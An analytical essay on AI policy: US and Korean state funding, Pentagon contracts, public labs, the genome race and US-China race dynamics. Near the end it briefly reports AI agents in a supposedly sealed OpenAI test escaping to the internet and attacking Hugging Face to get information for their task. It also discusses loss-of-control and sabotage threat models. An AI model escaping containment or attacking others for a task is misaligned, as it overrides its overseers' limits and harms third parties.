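President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, with an executive order on 24 November 2025. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

Little of this money appears to pay for frontier models. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 counted 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profit organisations (*美国正式启动创世纪计划*, 2026). The projects use AI for work such as designing nuclear reactors, finding battery materials and analysing particle physics experiments. Microsoft has promised to contribute $40 million in cloud and AI computing credits and $20 million in engineering help, and IBM has promised $50 million worth of access to quantum computers.

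The programme therefore hardly lowers the cost of the frontier labs' inputs. It might slightly increase the revenue they compete for, because scientists who get used to a company's models could become paying customers. It also increases demand for chips and people who know how to apply AI, but universities and national laboratories can rarely outbid a frontier lab for either.

Genesis also creates a race among the projects it funds. 虎嗅网 reports that they will compete for a second phase of funding after nine months, and that the head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects about one in ten to succeed. Some scientists worry that teams will chase quick results. But this pressure falls on scientific teams, and a rushed materials project does not endanger the public the way a rushed frontier model might.

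The programme is most likely to affect the labs as a signal of what Washington wants. The order, as quoted by the trade site CoinGeek, is meant to further "America's technological dominance and global strategic leadership", which a lab could take as a sign that Washington wants speed. But the administration has signalled this in many other ways, including by rejecting Amodei's call for a slower pace, so the labs probably learned little new from Genesis.

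### The Pentagon's contracts

Military contracts go directly to the frontier labs. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop AI for national security. Because the maximum was the same for all four, the awards did not favour the leader, but they gave each company a reason to seek any larger contracts that might follow.

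In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

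The dispute was about how the military could use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about the speed of development. OpenAI also said that its agreement had similar limits, which makes it hard to say whether standards fell. But labs could see that keeping a restriction might lose them the government's business, and that a rival was ready to take it. That business could be worth far more than the original $200 million. If the Pentagon also took business away from labs that delayed for safety testing, its contracts would push labs to develop AI faster.

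### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has made its labs compete openly for state support. In June 2025 the government started a contest to build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five teams entered, and judges eliminate some in each round.

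The judges removed two teams in January 2026. One was Naver Cloud, which many had expected to do well. The Korea Herald reported in *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* that the science ministry found Naver Cloud had adapted foreign models, although the contest required teams to train their own from scratch. The ministry then offered a place to a new or returning team. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined, and the start-up Motif Technologies took it.

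Motif was eliminated in August. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of model performance, while the other three companies' models scored between 31 and 37, according to Lee (2026) in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, with up to 35 from experts and 25 from users, and the ministry said Motif had done less well on practical use. Motif objected to the decision. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and the ministry planned to raise its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (The Korea Times, 2026).

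The third round was under way in October, and the ministry expects to name two winners in February 2027.

The contest affects the Korean race by making inputs cheaper and by offering a prize. The teams get chips that they would struggle to afford, and those that finish near the bottom lose them. After the first round, SK Telecom planned to add more languages and train on more data. Upstage planned to triple the size of its model in stages and recruit well-known researchers from Stanford and New York University, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). These plans look like racing, though the companies might have made some of them without the contest.

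The risk of elimination also discouraged companies from taking part. One industry insider told the newspaper that many saw limited returns for the risk, and losing in public can damage a company's reputation. A contest meant to build up national champions can therefore leave the country with fewer serious developers, or with strong ones outside the programme.

The scoring shows that a government can influence what labs compete over. Motif would have had a much better chance if only benchmarks had counted. LG got credit for reliability and risk management. More points for these qualities would encourage the teams to work on them, if the judges could measure them well.

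By September the government doubted that the original contest was enough, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how quickly frontier models were improving. It now plans to spend another 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a frontier model, starting in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that it will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. The state will take equity in return, and companies must match its investment with private money.

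South Korea will choose the lead developer of its planned frontier AI model by competitive tender after parliament votes on the budget in December, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). Single companies, consortia and companies set up for the project can all apply. Because the plan concentrates support on one developer, it is closer to Jensen and colleagues' large subsidy for one lab. But the lab's main rivals are American and Chinese companies that a Korean subsidy cannot discourage, so the lab has little reason to ease off and use its advantage to improve safety.

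The matching rule also guarantees private spending on the project, but a company could move that money from AI work it was already doing. The two programmes may also repeat each other's work. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University advises the government not to pay twice for datasets. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that anyone will want the original contest's models if the frontier project succeeds.

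### How much the sums matter

These programmes are small next to what the leading companies spend. In early 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to invest at least $175 billion that year, mostly in servers and data centres, though not all of it for frontier AI. The Pentagon's maximum of $200 million is about 0.1% of that sum. Korea's new programme equals 2% of it, and the Genesis Mission's $5 billion, which goes mostly to other organisations, about 3%.

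The money would matter slightly more to a lab that is not part of a technology giant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. If OpenAI received the full $200 million in one year and spent it all on research compute, it would cover 4% of that amount.

Crowding in makes little difference here. At Moretti and colleagues' figures of $0.85 and $6 of extra private research per public dollar, $200 million would bring in between $170 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher amount is less than 1% of Alphabet's planned investment.

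Their percentages would give a much larger answer, but they make no sense for companies that get so little from the state. If public money were 1% of a lab's research budget, a 10% increase in that money could raise private spending by 5% only if each added public dollar brought in about $50 of private money.

Current public funding is probably too small to change the American frontier labs' pace by making research cheaper. The prize matters more, but a few contracts would not change it much either. In Gan's formula, increasing the prize by 10% raises the hurdle for three labs only from 8.3% to 8.6% a month. The government has more influence through its signals about future rules and its power to exclude a company, as it did with Anthropic.

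In South Korea, public money can determine whether a company trains a large model. Ten thousand new chips would matter a great deal to a start-up like Upstage. Such support would probably bring more labs close to the frontier, though even the best Korean models are currently too far behind to put much pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic.

American funding could also become much larger. An Apollo-sized budget would be $244 billion a year, more than Alphabet plans to invest in 2026. If the government divided that money among competing labs, the value of θ would matter a great deal.

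## A public lab that competes with the companies

A government could also fund its own lab and leave the companies as they are. Adding a rival usually pushes everyone to go faster, but the companies may gain less from hurrying if they know the lab is careful and think it might win. Economists have studied public firms in private markets for decades. The survey *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* gives the usual reason for having such a firm, which is that it aims to improve social welfare, so the government can use it to regulate its private competitors.

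### How a careful lab could slow its rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public lab that enters the race cautiously can make society better off "in some environments". The same logic applies to private firms. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have this effect on the companies, and would also offer a safer way of reaching AGI.

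Rivals don't always respond this way, however. Gan works out what happens when one of N level labs slows down slightly. Every other lab then has a better chance of winning, which affects it in two ways. A month's lead now shifts its odds by more, which favours speed. But it also expects larger winnings, so the same improvement matters less to it. The second effect is stronger, and the rivals slow down, only if

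Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize and B is what a lab is worth whether or not it wins. The prize must be more than three times B with three labs, eight times with four and 15 times with five. Gan assumes that it is exactly three times, so three labs are on the boundary, and with four or five labs the others would speed up a little. A careful lab is therefore more likely to slow its rivals if there are few of them and winning matters a great deal.

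Gan does not model a public lab that joins the race, but his formulas can illustrate one. Suppose three private labs are level and a public lab enters. The table uses the version of his model in which every lab carries a fixed amount of danger.

| Public lab's position | Its chance of winning | Each private lab's hurdle (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| No public lab | – | 8.3 |
| One year behind | 12% | 8.2 |
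| Level | 25% | 8.0 |
| One year ahead | 45% | 7.3 |
| Two years ahead | 67% | 5.7 |

A public lab that is a year behind has almost no effect on the companies and adds some danger itself. In this example, it would raise the total probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%. A public lab helps much more if it is well ahead, but a careful lab will find it hard to get that far ahead. In Gan's main version, where an extra lab also reduces the share of the danger that each lab takes into account, a public lab one year behind would raise the hurdle to 10.9%.

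An older result is more favourable to public labs. *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) studies a patent race between a public firm and a private firm, neither of which learns from the other. Both invest less than two private firms would. The invention arrives later on average, but society is better off because the firms duplicate less work.

In that comparison the public firm replaces a private one, so there are still two rivals. The closest equivalent in AI would be a government buying an existing lab and running it in the public interest. Public firms do not always hold back in such models, either. In Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006), which also models a patent race, the public firm spends more on research than is good for society.

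### If the lab cannot keep its promise

A public lab might care more about catastrophe than the companies do and still behave just as they do. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who develop a risky technology and then use it to compete with each other. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but also make the technology less useful in the competition. Whenever the players settle on definite choices, they all choose the same level of restrictions, even if some worry about the risk much more than others. The public lab therefore needs something besides good intentions to stop it from matching its rivals.

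If nothing does, the public lab is just another competitor, and could even push the industry past the critical size that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify.

The lab is probably most tempted to break the promise when it is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour both influenced how safely the player developed. This is weak evidence about a government lab because the races were short, the main findings came from exploratory analysis, and an accident hurt only the player who took the risk. A public lab would presumably also consider harm to others.

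A public lab could use a lead to wait, like the leader that pauses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But if a rival caught up, the lab would have to decide again whether to stay cautious.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The best-known race between a public project and a company was to sequence the human genome, the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would produce its own sequence about four years sooner.

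Scientists on the public project said at first that they were not in a race with Celera, and that the company would produce at best a "rough draft" with many gaps. A few months later they announced plans to finish their own draft at roughly the same time as Celera, as The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* pointed out. The following March, they moved the date forward again.

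| When | The public project's plan or result |
|---|---|
| Before September 1998 | Complete sequence in 2005 |
| September 1998 | Working draft by the end of 2001, complete sequence in 2003 |
| March 1999 | Working draft by spring 2000, complete sequence by 2003 at the latest |
| June 2000 | Working draft announced |
| April 2003 | Complete sequence announced |

Some of this would have happened without Celera. Francis Collins, who led the American side, admitted that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect", but said the project would keep its new date even if Celera dropped out. Richard Gibbs, who ran one of the sequencing centres, said the project had already been two years ahead of schedule. Goodman reports both views in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, and adds that many people in industry did not believe them. Sequencing was also getting cheaper, and by March 1999 it cost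 20 to 30 cents a letter.

The evidence that Celera influenced the public project is stronger for the rough draft than for the final completion date. The public scientists made a rough draft a goal shortly after dismissing one as inferior. Within days of Celera's launch, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, also increased its funding so that its sequencing centre could aim for a third of the genome instead of a sixth, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. The trust was already considering a request to speed up the work, so Celera may have affected only the timing or size of the increase.

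In March 1999 the American genome institute, NHGRI, awarded $81.6 million to three university groups, and the Wellcome Trust set aside about $77 million for the next year, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. The project's leaders credited the earlier date to efficient sequencing. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* noted that some researchers credited the race. Both were probably right, since cheaper sequencing made the new date possible and competition from Celera gave the project a reason to adopt it.

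The two sides announced their results together at the White House on 26 June 2000. In late April, Collins had called Ari Patrinos of the Energy Department to ask for help in making peace, and Patrinos invited him and Venter to his house for beer and pizza. The talks took four meetings, according to the *White House Press Briefing* (2000). The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* called the race a dead heat, but the trade press put the public side months to years behind.

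NHGRI estimates that the draft cost the public project about $300 million worldwide and that finishing the sequence cost another $150 million. Celera's spending is usually put at around $300 million too. The United States spent $2.7 billion on the whole public programme, a figure people often compare with Celera's, but that sum also paid for maps, new technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics.

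### Free data and a smaller prize

The public project put its data online every 24 hours, and anyone could use it, including Celera. Celera sold its own data by subscription, so knowledge passed mainly from the public project to Celera. Bioprocess Online's *Human genome sequence declared finished at White House ceremony* (2000) reported general agreement that Celera might not have finished so soon without the public data. A public AI lab that published its methods would help its rivals in the same way. Gan finds that labs would slow down if all of them published everything at once, but a lab that publishes alone only shortens everyone else's work.

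Free data also made the raw sequence harder to sell. Venter told reporters that Celera would make its money by interpreting the genome, and the company had filed for about two dozen gene patents by then. The public project planned to finish some regions first, possibly to make them public before companies could own them.

A public AI lab could likewise reduce the prize by giving away what the companies hope to sell. In Gan's formula for three labs, halving the prize lowers the hurdle about as much as a public lab two years ahead would. But the lab would have to give away models nearly as good as the companies', and people who wanted to misuse them could get them too.

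### What speed cost in quality

The public project's working draft was to cover at least 90% of the genome with 99% accuracy, or one error in every 100 letters. The project's standard for finished sequence was one error in 10,000. Goodman describes worries among the planners that the draft would waste money and that someone might later declare it good enough and stop there.

The public scientists postponed quality but did not give it up. The human genome sequence they completed in April 2003 covered about 99% of the gene-containing regions at 99.99% accuracy, according to NHGRI (2003). A written standard that they had agreed on before the race began probably helped.

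The public project cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters, worked out where each belonged, and then sequenced them. Celera saved time by sequencing fragments of the whole genome without locating them first, and relied on a computer to put them in order. This method could misplace passages that occur many times in the genome, but it had worked well on the fruit fly, with less than one error per million letters by Venter's account. After the June announcement, Celera was already working on the mouse, while the public project spent nearly three more years closing gaps.

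### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the genome race, a private company, Celera, set out to compete with an existing public project. A public AI lab would instead be joining a race among companies, so the genome race is better evidence of how officials react to competition than of how companies would react to a careful public lab. Celera showed no sign of slowing down for the public project.

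The genome project also faced a different kind of danger. A mistake in its draft could mislead a researcher until somebody corrected it, so the project could safely publish first and check later. A lab that releases a dangerous AI system may not get the chance to correct it. The genome project's good record on quality is therefore little reassurance about AI, because it depended on doing the careful work after the race.

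Going faster also suited the public genome project's purpose, because it could release more data before companies patented it. A cautious AI lab would have to resist going faster. The genome race also had an end, while AI companies that finish one model start on the next. Once both sides had a draft of the genome, they had much less to fight over, which must have made peace easier.

### Public AI in Switzerland and Europe

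UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country pursuing something similar to the safety-first public project in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The Swiss effort is public but too small to fill that role. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on material in more than 1,000 languages. They published the model, its training data and their methods so that others could inspect and adapt it.

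The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two figures, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly one-eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released a few months earlier. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the Swiss developers were nearly three years behind on this measure. Gan's formula would give them less than a 3% chance against three evenly matched companies, and the companies' hurdle would not noticeably change.

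European plans are larger but less focused on one model. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to share a research centre as they share CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to put €20 billion towards "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it has compared the plan to CERN. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, each gigafactory would need 150 to 200 megawatts, around a fifth of the power of Colossus 2's computing equipment. The gigafactories are also meant to serve many companies and researchers, so no single team would have all the chips.

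The Commission launched its RAISE programme as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. The programme comes closer to a shared research centre, pooling compute, data and researchers for scientists who use AI. It would be useful to European science, but it is not a serious competitor to OpenAI or Anthropic.

None of these efforts is close enough to the frontier to change the leading companies' pace. They may matter in other ways, such as by giving independent researchers a model they can examine in full. If the gigafactories made several European companies competitive, they would add private rivals rather than a careful public lab.

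### Whether ministers would let the lab lose

A public lab with a real chance of winning would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the ministers who funded it would have to explain any delay. In 1999, when the genome project moved up the date for its draft, Vice President Al Gore said he was "thrilled" that it was a year and a half ahead of schedule. Ministers might welcome speed from an AI lab in the same way, and they would find it harder to defend a lab that held back a model for safety reasons while a company sold a similar one.

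A public lab's promise of caution will change the companies' behaviour only if they believe both that the lab will stay careful and that it could still win the race. If they expect ministers to demand more speed as soon as the lab falls behind, they will treat the promise as temporary and keep racing. They can mostly ignore the lab if they expect ministers to let it lose.

The government could make the first belief more reasonable by preventing ministers from breaking the promise on their own. For example, a law could fix the share of the lab's resources that goes to safety and let an independent board stop a training run. Parliament could still repeal the law, and would face the most pressure to do so when the lab was falling behind the companies.

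The second belief depends on resources. By Gan's square-root rule, a public lab with four times a company's compute could match its pace with a research share of 12.5% instead of 50%. That would leave plenty of compute for safety, and ministers would have less reason to interfere because the lab would not be falling behind. But a government that wanted such a careful lab would have to outspend every company in the race and keep paying for compute that the lab deliberately did not use to go faster.

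## How other countries respond to a national programme

If the American labs merged, or a public lab persuaded them to slow down, foreign competitors would still be in the race. Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Merging three equally advanced labs lowers the racing hurdle from 8.3% a month to 0.25% if no rival remains, but only to 5.0% if the merged project faces one equally advanced Chinese project.

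Even that may be too hopeful, because a government may care more about winning than a company does. A company that comes second still has customers, but a government may expect the winner to dominate it. In the formula, the prize share is 1 when only winning has any value, which gives two level rivals a hurdle of 8.0%. A merger that replaced a race among three companies with an all-or-nothing race between two states would leave the pressure to hurry almost unchanged.

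Chinese labs are behind American ones, by 6 to 12 months according to Amodei. The best argument that a national programme would reduce racing abroad is that it could widen this gap.

### A faster start and a later pause

If a merged project speeds up early, it can slow down later and still finish first, as Hadshar and Davidson point out. The larger its lead, the longer it can pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when racing would do the most harm.

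The table extends the earlier merger example, in which pooling compute cut the American finish time from 18 months to 12.5. The Chinese dates are invented.

| What happens | American finish (months) | Chinese finish (months) | American lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges its labs | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| Only the United States merges | 12.5 | 27 | 14.5 |
| Both merge and save the same time | 12.5 | 21.5 | 9 |
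| Both merge and China saves more | 12.5 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Only the United States merges, and China steals the finished model | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The United States' lead grows only if China does not respond. If both countries merge their AI projects and save the same amount of time, the United States can pause for exactly as long as before, but both reach the dangerous stage 5.5 months sooner, which leaves researchers less time to learn how to control the systems.

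Hadshar and Davidson think China might well respond to a US project, and might merge its labs more efficiently than the United States would. It might also try harder to steal the US project's models. One project would probably be more secure than several companies, but it might attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. China could also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Hadshar and Davidson say the overall effect on the race with China is unclear, but their best guess is that the race would intensify.

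A lead also helps safety only if someone is willing to use it up by slowing down, which would be politically hard in a project founded to beat China. American officials describe AI as a contest to win. The Energy Department wrote in a post that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN," as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

In September 2026 President Trump said the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Under the lead argument, a margin like that provides time for safety work, but Trump treated it as something to protect. He might think differently if a project's scientists told him that its next system was dangerous, but his remarks suggest that a long lead would not produce a pause by itself.

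### The case for trying to get there first

The strongest case for a national push is that holding back could be even more dangerous. The Commission recommended its Manhattan-style programme out of concern about China, and Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the view down into four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it can dominate everyone else.
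- A country's security therefore depends on who gets it.
- Some other country is racing or will race.

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), but one of their examples makes the case for it clear. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, leading to either the same loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control will go ahead, even though it risks human extinction.

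Aschenbrenner also thought that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to do more safety work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a lot would have to go right for this plan to work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. American leaders would also have to want a safety regime once they were ahead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current administration does.

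The example from Katzke and Futerman also assumes that the chance of China going ahead stays at 20% whatever the US does. If American restraint lowered that chance to 5%, stopping would be the safer choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reply in *Against racing to AGI* is that no country is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that it must. They leave open what a country should do if it knows that its opponent will race regardless.

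### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind a race between states are true, racing is extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what is at stake.

The first danger is war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons, they would have reason to attack its data centres before it was completed, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike. China might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. Secrecy might help, but a rival could monitor energy use, chip supplies and the movements of researchers. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would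 require a race so close that the United States had no lead it could use to work on safety.

If China can steal the project's work, it keeps up and the United States gains little by racing. But security good enough to prevent theft gives China more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. Such rapid improvement would also leave researchers the least time to develop methods of control. The third danger, which Hadshar and Davidson also fear, is that the people in charge of a project meant to defend democracy could seize power at home and end it.

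The trap depends on these assumptions. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, a race is less likely to cause a war, but there is also less reason to race.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence put states in a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is always the better choice. The table compares Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for one country with the two sets of payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss.

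| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trust dilemma's values come from Katzke and Futerman's text rather than their printed table, which appears to list the second player's payoff first. All the numbers are illustrative.

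Suppose a country in the trust dilemma thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better if p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think countries could rely on quite imperfect ways of checking on each other.

The threshold is low because they assume that winning a race is worth little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival.

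Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum overstate how much their revised payoffs support restraint. They lower the payoff when both countries race because of the risk of catastrophe, and lower the payoff from racing alone because a lead might not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back would favour racing. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their other point, that one country's choice influences the other's.

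Governments also act on the payoffs they expect, which may not be the true ones. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but less worried about losing control. A leader who expects large benefits from AI and little danger will see a prisoner's dilemma even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the true payoffs. A government can understand the danger and still race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

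### Would rivals sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument, a threatened state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Any of these would cost it less than a huge AI programme of its own. If every major power expected such attacks, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

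On this view, a national project that gathered its chips in a few places would be especially exposed. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that security measures that keep spies out tend to concentrate the work, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but see several problems. As algorithms and chips keep improving, developers might eventually no longer need the large data centres that a rival could threaten. Better security could rule out sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A government might also wrongly conclude that its rival was secretly training a dangerous system, and strike.

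A state also seems unlikely to carry out such a threat against a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over research that looked harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict. But players in a game risk nothing by attacking, so the result is weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

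### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Much of this debate draws on the history of the atomic bomb, which is less encouraging for a national race than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the American project, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Albert Einstein signed the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about German work on uranium, and Gibbons recounts that he later called signing it his biggest regret.

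The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years, from 1945 to 1949, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), and Soviet spies had obtained key information from the Manhattan Project.

In September 2026, Gibbons described further differences between the bomb and AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions of people, but no one elected them, and they answer mainly to investors. A national project could give those decisions to elected leaders, though Gibbons herself calls for oversight and regulation of every company.

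Her other main point is about surety, the nuclear planners' term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. States guard their warheads closely, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Even the systems they try to contain can get out. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet, and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task.

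This weakens the argument about protecting a lead. Rivals can study a model that millions of people use, but a government that withheld its best models to protect its lead would lose the revenue that pays for much of their development. Adam Tooze (2026), an economic historian writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, adds that AI grew out of the search and advertising businesses, so comparing it to Los Alamos oversimplifies its origins.

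The race for the bomb also had a clearer finishing line. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI increases by degrees, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require a lead of many capability levels. If so, the leaders of a national project might never feel safe enough to slow down.

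### Has China started to race?

The available evidence suggests that China has not responded to American announcements with a crash programme of its own. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, at least in public. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They cite a December 2025 report in Nature on China's plan to lead the world in regulating AI, but also an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

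American policy has been inconsistent too. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A country that put winning the race above everything else would be unlikely to do that.

None of this shows how China would respond to a merger of the American labs, because the United States has not tried one. But the American reaction to an earlier Chinese plan suggests that China's response could be strong. In 2017 China set itself the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Two people in those circles compared the moment to the space race in an article sponsored by a defence contractor. A centralised American project would be a much clearer signal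 than the Chinese plan.

### Pressure on the companies

Fear of a foreign rival can speed up American labs whether or not the rival is racing. Transformer describes how technology companies used competition with China to argue for lighter regulation, military contracts and export controls. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". He co-wrote the paper warning that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance the same year.

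Some of these executives surely believed their argument, but it was also useful to them, and their customers can later use it to make demands of them. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2026 the defence secretary signed a memo that required military systems to allow the replacement of components "at commercial velocity" and linked this requirement to an "AI arms race". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the memo treats the race as a settled fact.

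A military that can easily replace one model with another depends less on any single lab, which may be good for security. But a lab that delays a release for testing could then lose its place to a faster rival. The managers of a centralised project would face the same pressure because they would have to explain to the president why China was catching up, even though they would not have to worry about losing the contract to another American company.

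### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though mostly about accidents and military use. At a summit in South Korea in October 2025, Xi Jinping listed AI among the areas where the two countries could work together. It was unclear how the White House responded, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025).

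The two governments went further at the Washington summit in September 2026, announcing a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduling a dialogue on AI for November. CBS News reported that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. An incident channel could help if, for example, one country's AI agents attacked a company in the other and officials needed to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

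Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both versions.

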